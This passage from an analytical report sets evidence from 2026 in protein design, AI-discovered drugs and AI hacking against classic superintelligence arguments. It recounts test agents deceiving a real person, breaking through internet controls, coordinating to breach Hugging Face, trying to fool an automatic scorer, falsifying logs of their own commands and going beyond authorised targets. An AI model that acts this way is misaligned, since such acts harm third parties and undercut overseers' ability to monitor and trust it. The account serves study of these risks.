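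The faulty prompt doesn't explain everything, because in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly and went outside anyway. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI considered the incident its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instruction. AISI hadn't told the agent not to deceive people, because it hadn't thought that such an instruction was necessary. It can't say when the agent understood that the people were real, or whether it took them for part of the exercise.

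Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy still holds, but it is less reassuring than he thought. As far as anyone can tell from these runs, he was right that intelligence hasn't brought a will of its own. But knowing that the agent was only trying to finish its assignment wouldn't have helped the volunteer. The cheating that METR found also blurs the distinction. A model that pursues a high score when its user wanted the problem solved is not quite doing the assigned task or pursuing a goal of its own. It seems to have learned to do this in training, where developers reward high scores.

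If overreach is a habit, developers may be able to train it away. After its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it stays within bounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own test of its own models. Within weeks of Astra's launch in September, OpenAI abandoned plans to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, as Live Science notes. According to press reports, that model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

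### Power tools

Etzioni has helped build agents as a co-founder of Vercept. He told GeekWire in early 2026 that he had grown so tired of following ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions that he asked it which of them was working for the other. He thinks agents are useful for small, specific jobs, but one may save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. He said that "we haven't achieved artificial reliability", which is consistent with Naam's figures.

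Some months before the UK test, he also rejected a claim by Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, that agents are the beginning of a new digital species. Etzioni called them only "power tools" that do work for people. If a tool is something without goals of its own, the test gives no reason to disagree with him. But the comparison is imperfect, because a drill that hits a steel plate stops or breaks and does not look for a way into another building.

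Etzioni does worry about the harm agents could do. He called Moltbook, a social network for bots that attracted 1.6 million agents over a weekend, a "security nightmare" because the agents had access to private information while reading text that nobody controlled. He also fears that people will use thousands of agents to flood school board and mayoral elections with fake media. In both cases, the harm would come from agents following someone's instructions.

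Etzioni's proposals for regulation suit this kind of danger better than his argument about calculators does. In the 2017 lecture, he called for an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system and for a law holding a system's operator or manufacturer responsible for what it does, so that nobody can plead "My AI did it". That law would be demanding. In the UK test, it could make a government safety institute answerable for an attack that it hadn't ordered and that its security staff discovered about three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began.

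## Biology: what scientific knowledge buys in a laboratory

The first step in Bostrom's mail-ordered DNA example is to work out how proteins fold, and machines can already do much of this. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, did well enough in a demanding test that many biologists considered the core of the problem solved. That was six years after *Superintelligence* appeared, and nobody thinks AlphaFold is a superintelligence. Biology is therefore a good place to check the objection that knowledge achieves little without the means to use it, which is the point of Davis's genius in the Neolithic village and Brooks's slowly rewired factories.

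### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein's folded shape largely determines what it can do. Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from its gene. Finding the shape used to require an experiment, such as growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, which could take months or years.

AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids alone. It compares the chain with related chains from other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds. AlphaFold learned to infer shapes from such hints by training on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over roughly fifty years and placed in a public archive.

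Unusually good evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, a blind test that researchers have run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published, and give entrants only the sequences, so the entrants can't have seen the answers. The organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how much of the chain lies close to its true position, and informally treat about 90 as comparable with an experiment. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. DeepMind reported in *Nature* the next year that its median error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

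In 2023 Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some very confident ones were wrong in places. They called the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

A biologist also can't tell from the shape alone what job the protein does in a cell, or what will happen to a patient if a drug blocks it. Many proteins move between several shapes, while AlphaFold usually gives one. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, notes that structure prediction was still good enough for one AI-designed drug because its target has a dominant shape that a drug can fit.

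Bostrom's machine must also solve the reverse problem of finding a protein that will do a given job. Researchers have made real progress on this too, and David Baker's work on designing new proteins earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, alongside two of AlphaFold's creators. General-purpose AI systems can now run the design software. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules by about four times, in under four weeks. But the same post announces a competition whose sponsors will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs, because nobody knows whether a designed protein works until someone has made and tested it.

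AlphaFold didn't give DeepMind much power over anyone. By the summer of 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built a program that came close to its accuracy, and DeepMind later gave away predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Even if DeepMind had kept those predictions secret, it couldn't have stopped Baker's group from catching up.

### Drugs designed with AI

Medicine is a harder test, because a drug has to work in a sick person. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Companies first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, then look for a molecule that acts on it. After animal tests, they try the molecule on people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, phase 2 looks for the first signs of benefit, and phase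 3 measures the benefit in a larger group.

The best-documented case is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and has a median survival of three to four years. Insilico used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for formal preclinical testing. It also reports a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

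In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could blow out after a full breath. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reported in 2025 that the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the placebo group lost an average of 20.3 (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6). This is encouraging, but the two intervals overlap, and a few unusual patients can shift the average of a group that small. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* notes that side effects were about as common on the placebo as on the drug, and that the researchers wanted longer and larger trials.

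One of those has begun. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken the drug in a phase 3 trial, which should enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and treat each of them for 52 weeks. The trial's lead investigator expects the process from the start of phase 3 to final approval to take three to four years "under favorable conditions". That is at least twice as long as the 18 months of discovery, and faster discovery would not shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

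Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda acquired for $4 billion, is much closer to approval. Whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable, because the companies that designed it relied heavily on physical simulations of how molecules bind, with some help from machine learning, and Takeda's announcement doesn't mention AI. Its results are far stronger than rentosertib's. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two trials 61.3% and 51.9% of patients had at least a 90% improvement in their symptom score after 16 weeks, against 5% and 4% on a placebo. Takeda says the FDA, the American drug regulator, should decide on it in the first quarter of 2027.

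| Drug | Disease | Position in late 2026 | People tested | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Under FDA review | Nearly 3,000 | Clearly better than placebo and an older drug |
| Rentosertib | Pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 3 began in September | 78 healthy people and 71 patients, with 320 more planned | Promising but uncertain |
| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Stopped | One early trial | Did not advance |
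| ISM9528 | Pain | Exploratory phase 1 | 1 | Too early to judge |

Part of the difference between the first two drugs is that Takeda's acts on TYK2, a protein that rivals had already shown to be a good target. Designing a better molecule for a known target is largely a chemistry problem, and computers are good at those. Insilico also had to be right about what causes the disease, which only trials in patients can show. Bilodeau reports a similar pattern across the field, where AI-discovered drugs tend to succeed more often than others in phase 1 but may lose that advantage in later phases.

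AI has sped up the choice of targets and the design of molecules. By late August 2026, Insilico had named nine new drug candidates that year, a record for the company. But AI hasn't shortened the wait to see whether a drug has slowed a lung disease, because that depends on how fast the disease progresses.

Developers can sometimes get results sooner by choosing which disease to treat. Insilico named its pain drug ISM9528 as a candidate in July 2026 and gave it to a person within four months. Pain drugs can be tested quickly because researchers can apply a mild electric shock or a chilli extract to a volunteer and measure the drug's effect within hours. But Insilico Medicine's *Establishing Local R&D Loop in Abu Dhabi* (2026) discloses that the only volunteer was the company's founder and chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, who knew what he was taking. His test can show that the dose didn't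 harm him, but his position and his knowledge of what he took make him a very poor judge of whether the drug works.

### Novices at the bench

The machine in Bostrom's scenario finds a stranger and tells him what to do with some vials, rather than running a clinical trial, so it matters how well an AI system can guide an untrained person through laboratory work.

The difficulty is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions don't fully convey. A cook knows from the feel of dough when to stop kneading. Similarly, a biologist can tell at a glance through a microscope that cells are unhealthy, but may struggle to explain how.

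Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best language models of the time, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

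The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, so the models made no detectable difference.

The models may have helped with individual tasks. The clearest case was growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, and the model users succeeded about six days sooner on average. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean the models make success less likely, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

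The tacit skill that lab work requires seems to explain some of this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video shows how to do the work by hand. As the weeks passed, people with models thought less of them, while those without became more convinced that they were missing something. But the models also made mistakes unrelated to manual skill. They often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice couldn't tell.

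The control group's results count against the view that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. More than half of the people without an AI system taught themselves to grow human cells in eight weeks. The researchers hadn't expected that, because scientists usually learn the skill from a mentor.

The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit either. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out buying equipment and setting up a laboratory, which would presumably have made the work harder for everyone.

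The trial's models and participants also limit what it can tell us about 2026. The participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer ones. A better model might catch its own mistakes or prompt users to upload a picture of the dish, whereas 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture. An AI system with money could also hire a trained technician instead of relying on a novice, and lie about the purpose of the work.

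That is why Anthropic's more recent warning doesn't contradict the trial. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A well-resourced group already has trained hands and equipment, so it may lack the expert advice that models are good at giving. Anthropic still judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a laboratory trial with experienced people would be better evidence.

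### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, had conceded much of the critics' case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of a machine that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person, but he denies that they could transform the world in days. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", which is close to what Brooks had been saying, and lists five things that would limit what intelligence could do.

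Amodei's later essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition of a powerful machine. The limits he listed when writing about cures should therefore also apply to a hostile machine, with one large exception.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Would it hold back a hostile machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Yes |
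| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without results from accelerators | Yes, until it can collect the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Yes |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, trial rules and people's habits | Only where it needs people's cooperation |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Yes |

Amodei makes an exception for AI systems that don't share human values, which he calls a different subject. A system that does share them, he says, wouldn't want to break laws or hurt people. Much of the delay in medicine comes from having to show that a treatment is safe, which somebody who wants to do harm doesn't need to do. The slow progress of rentosertib is therefore weak evidence that a hostile machine would also be slow, though such a machine would still have to find out whether its designs worked.

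Even with these limits, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, drive most of the field's progress, and he thinks better minds would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had also known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s but took about 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

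The delay over CRISPR is his best evidence, though for a good part of those 25 years researchers were running experiments to find out what the repeats were for. He acknowledges that his tenfold figure is a guess, and he runs a company that sells the machines he is describing. His case against a hundredfold figure is more persuasive. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and he thinks researchers must repeat this cycle an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

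### Needing fewer experiments

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* disputes that last point, and doesn't see how anybody can be confident that a much smarter machine would find no way around these bottlenecks. The disagreement is about $k$, the factor from the discussion of Davis by which a cleverer planner cuts the physical work.

AlphaFold shows that $k$ can be large. A biologist who only needs a protein's rough shape can now get it in minutes without growing a crystal. But AlphaFold could replace so many experiments only because people had already done 170,000 of them. Biologists have no comparable archive of the effects of blocking a given protein in a living person. A machine would have to do many more experiments to build one.

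Amodei gives a good reason to think that clinical trials could shrink too. Many are large because the drugs barely work. Let $d$ be a drug's average benefit divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) between patients. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares the drug with a placebo needs about

$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$

patients in each group. If $d$ is 0.25, that means 256 patients per group. If $d$ is 1, it means 16. A drug that works four times as well needs a sixteenth of the patients, so a scientist who can design better drugs also needs smaller experiments. Amodei points out that the first COVID vaccines of the mRNA type, which worked very well, got through in nine months.

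The number of patients needed to detect a rare side effect doesn't depend on how well the drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in $N$, a company has to treat about $3N$ people. For a side effect that affects one in a thousand, that is 3,000 people, roughly as many as Takeda tested. A machine could avoid such large trials only if it could predict rare side effects from the molecule, which would require data on living people that nobody has yet.

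So $k$ is large where people have already collected the data and seems to be small where they haven't. This is less than Bostrom's argument requires, but much more than Davis allowed.

### An enzyme system with more than one discoverer

Anthropic set up a biology group in the spring of 2026 to see whether AI could speed up discoveries like CRISPR. On 23 September it announced a first result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), saying its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

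About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says this would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

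Anthropic claims less than the headline suggests. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* points out. Anthropic says only that Claude seems to have been the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Nobody knows what the system does, and other scientists hadn't reviewed the paper when Anthropic announced it.

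Within days, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed even the narrower claim, the Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said his group had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude while using it, and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work.

If the Copenhagen group's work somehow reached the agents, they repeated a human discovery. The group's use of Claude doesn't establish that it did, because a model doesn't normally carry one customer's conversation over to another user. Settling this would require checking the agents' records and whether Anthropic had trained the model on the group's conversations. The group and the agents quite possibly found the system independently. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had described a similar but distinct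 system, so this kind of discovery was evidently within reach of several groups.

Even if Anthropic is entirely right about priority, comparing 21 hours with four years doesn't show that Claude is more than a thousand times faster. The 21 hours covered a search through sequences that other people had collected. Biologists who study a system for four years presumably spend much of that time trying to find out what it does, which Anthropic's team hasn't found out. The agents' search was still useful. Amodei attributed the long delay over CRISPR to nobody making the connection, and a machine that reads 200,000 genes in a day will miss fewer connections.

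### From proteins to nanotechnology

In the last step of Bostrom's example, the machine moves from a crude device made of proteins to factories that place individual atoms. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular "assemblers" in the 1980s, and chemists and physicists have argued about it since.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked Drexler's idea of a molecular assembler in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler would need several tiny arms to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and that arms made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. The arms would also be sticky, because some atoms would stay bonded to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such arms. He also pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, as proof that molecular machines can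 assemble things.

This is a good answer to the claim that nothing of the kind can exist. But Smalley replied in 2003 that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make most of the materials that technology depends on, such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler's hard, dry machines would need a different chemistry, and nobody had shown how to get to it from proteins. The physicist Richard Jones added that very small parts don't behave like scaled-down gears. In water, molecules constantly hit the parts, which also tend to stick to each other. Living cells have floppy parts that use both effects, while a rigid machine would have to resist them.

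The American National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient it might become. That still seems the fairest verdict. Cells show that molecular factories are possible, so a machine that designed new ones out of proteins would break no law of physics. Nobody knows whether those protein factories could build the kind of assembler Drexler described, and nobody has built one in the twenty years since the review.

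Suppose that it can be done. Each device in Bostrom's story builds the next, so the machine can't start on the third before the second works. If the climb takes $g$ generations, each attempt takes a time $t$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time is

$T = \frac{g\,t}{p}$

Ten generations, at three days per attempt and one success in ten attempts, take an average of 300 days. A machine that never made a mistake would need 30. Greater intelligence raises the success rate $p$, but it can't take the total below 30 days unless it also shortens each attempt.

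A less intelligent machine could get most of the same gain with more equipment. If it tried twenty designs at once, each with a one-in-ten chance of working, at least one would work about 88% of the time, and the climb would take about 34 days. This assumes that the designs fail independently. If the machine has misunderstood something basic about how proteins behave, all twenty will fail, and it will have to do experiments to find out why. Nobody can reliably estimate $p$ for a technology that doesn't exist, and Bostrom in effect sets it at 1 in his story.

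## Computer networks: where machines met little physical resistance

Among Bostrom's six superpowers, hacking should meet the least friction. A program that breaks into a computer acts only on other programs, whereas a drug has to work in a patient, and the intruder usually learns within seconds whether the program worked. In the arithmetic about speed, the share of the work that is thinking, $p$, is close to 1. Brooks's point about slow deployment doesn't apply much here, because an intruder uses machines that their owners installed years ago. The remaining friction must come mostly from the people defending the network and from the intruder's need for computers to run on.

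### A company built to be attacked

A cyber range is a network of computers that testers build so someone can attack it safely. Simpler tests hide a piece of text, called a flag, behind a weakness in one system. In a range, the attacker has to get through many machines in a workable order, since each step usually depends on the one before.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Anthropic's newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 and was the first to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

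A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so luck could explain the difference. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

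Both ranges are easier than a well-run company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network. Nobody is watching, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

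The missing penalty matters a good deal. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $c$ the chance that it fails and gets the attacker caught and shut out for good. In the remaining cases the attempt fails quietly and the attacker can try again. If these chances stay the same, the attacker's chance of getting in eventually is

$\frac{s}{s+c}$

With $s = 0.3$ and no risk of being caught, the attacker is certain to succeed if it keeps trying. If defenders catch half of the failed attempts, $c$ is 0.35 and the attacker's chance of success falls to 46%. If they catch every failure, it falls to 30%. Defenders therefore gain a lot from noticing failed attacks, even if they fix no flaws. But an attacker with a thousand possible targets may tolerate being shut out of most of them.

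### Doubling times

AISI also measures a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is growth of nearly six times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

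The exact rate is uncertain, partly because human experts have attempted just over a third of the tasks against the clock, and the other times are estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI's tasks, like METR's, are now too short to measure the best models. AISI also limits how much text each model may process per task, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Because of this limit, the published horizons understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

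But the tasks are self-contained puzzles, unlike real attacks. Epoch AI, a group that tracks progress in AI, reports a common sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to infer real-world power directly from benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do, because OpenAI filters dangerous hacking requests in the versions it sells. In July, agents without those filters encountered a real company's network.

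### From a missing file to an intrusion

The first signs appeared in May, while OpenAI was training new models. It kept many of its agents off the internet but let them fetch software from an internal store. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed. Four days later, an agent missing a different file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access around that time.

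On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI took the store offline only after the agents' traffic crashed it on 4 July, and then fixed the flaws it had found. When OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, the security incident responders still hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating.

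The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 total but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another, since an agent with a solvable task could simply solve it.

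OpenAI let three researchers from outside AI safety organisations examine what happened next. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out how to leave messages in the rebuilt store, and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

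About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

By 9 July agents had reached the open internet. The next day one of them found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed on the web. Several agents also asked the owners of private datasets for access. A few got it, but others got no reply. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information, and hundreds of agents left their tasks to join in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the servers. About 700 agents took part.

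Just as Amodei predicted, his fourth limit on intelligence, the need for people's cooperation, delayed the agents only until they no longer needed to ask permission.

OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never went into use. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, and that the software it distributes was clean. Cotra still called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving (quoted in Defense One,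 2026).

### Seven hundred agents and one mistake

OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) gave the same account in July and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

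The second account explains more. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents could calculate the correct flag for any task, so they hardly needed to steal answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had got the flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a cheat look honest, and hoped to find clues in other people's test runs stored at Hugging Face.

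OpenAI wasn't running that check, and the agents had attacked a company because they were mistaken about how their work was being marked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated and received a perfect score.

This case doesn't fully support either side of the older argument. Hundreds of agents shared information and divided up the work, and many ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. One coordinating agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. This cooperation gives some support to Bostrom's claim that copies of a machine would avoid the selfishness and rivalry that slow down human organisations, though the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts. But almost none of their effort was useful, because they all started from the same false belief, and more agents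 and faster thinking didn't correct it. The easiest experiment was to submit one calculated flag, but the agents avoided it because they expected to fail.

The agents also developed a way to hide what they did by falsifying the record of their own commands. About 7% of the transcripts that the researchers examined contained such falsifications, all of them small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it handed over. Wherever the agents explained their purpose, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. They discussed the deception openly in their written reasoning and made no effort to hide it, whereas the machine Bostrom described would have been more careful.

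These findings are somewhat uncertain. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free computing and could remove non-public information before publication. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but the account of the agents' motives depends more on the model's reading. The researchers did check many passages themselves.

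### How it ended

Most of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, since the agents hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. The remaining agents kept breaking into systems until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face had found the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, in which a language model sorts through security alerts to find the ones that matter. To reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s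 Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from the first recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July to the last at 14:14 on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI learned that its agents were involved only on 20 July, after an alarm about its internal systems. Agents running on a different model had found keys that earlier agents had left in the store, and had used them to regain administrator access.

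Those leftovers let later agents continue from where the first ones had stopped, which is the closest thing to survival in the episode. There's no sign that the first agents planned this. When Hugging Face cancelled the credentials, some of the remaining agents assumed the loss of access was a temporary fault and waited for it to pass, which isn't how a machine fighting for control would behave.

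Davis's off switch worked, though not very quickly. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down every task running on that family of models. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. The model wasn't resisting, and it was running on OpenAI's own computers.

Warnings had come much earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed some of them and failed to act on others. Staff first saw agents on the internet without permission on 26 May, but OpenAI did not understand what had happened until 20 July, 55 days later. For Etzioni's canaries, this is the delay $d$ between a sign appearing and people acting on it. It was about a hundred times as long as the agents needed to get from one server to administrator access. One of the outside investigators, writing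 in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Nobody can know that, but what happened in May and June is a reason not to count on a warning being enough.

### Other companies' agents

Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, starting in April. In one case, malware that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

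| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Hugging Face | Three organisations |
| How they came to reach real systems | They broke through controls meant to keep them off the internet | The company had set up the tests wrongly |
| When it happened | July 2026 | From April 2026 |
| When the AI company disclosed it | 21 July | 30 July |

The two cases call for different remedies. Anthropic could have prevented its breaches by setting up its tests properly. OpenAI had put barriers in place, but its agents found unknown flaws in them. In the UK test described in August's incident report, AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. All three cases happened in tests of hacking, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary customer's agent would do such a thing.

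### Were machines so different from human intruders?

Davis thought protecting critical systems against AI would be "not very different" from protecting them against human saboteurs. The July intrusion supports him on what defenders have to do. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Much of the damage came through exposed credentials, as in many human attacks, and the remedy is still to give each account as little access as possible and replace its credentials often.

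But speed and autonomy make a large practical difference. A gang of 700 skilled human intruders would be expensive to recruit and hard to keep secret, whereas this group of agents formed by accident in three days. OpenAI concludes that defenders should stop assuming attackers are limited by human attention and coordination. A company that reads its alerts on Monday morning may be reasonably safe from an intruder who needs two weeks, but these agents did most of their damage in one weekend.

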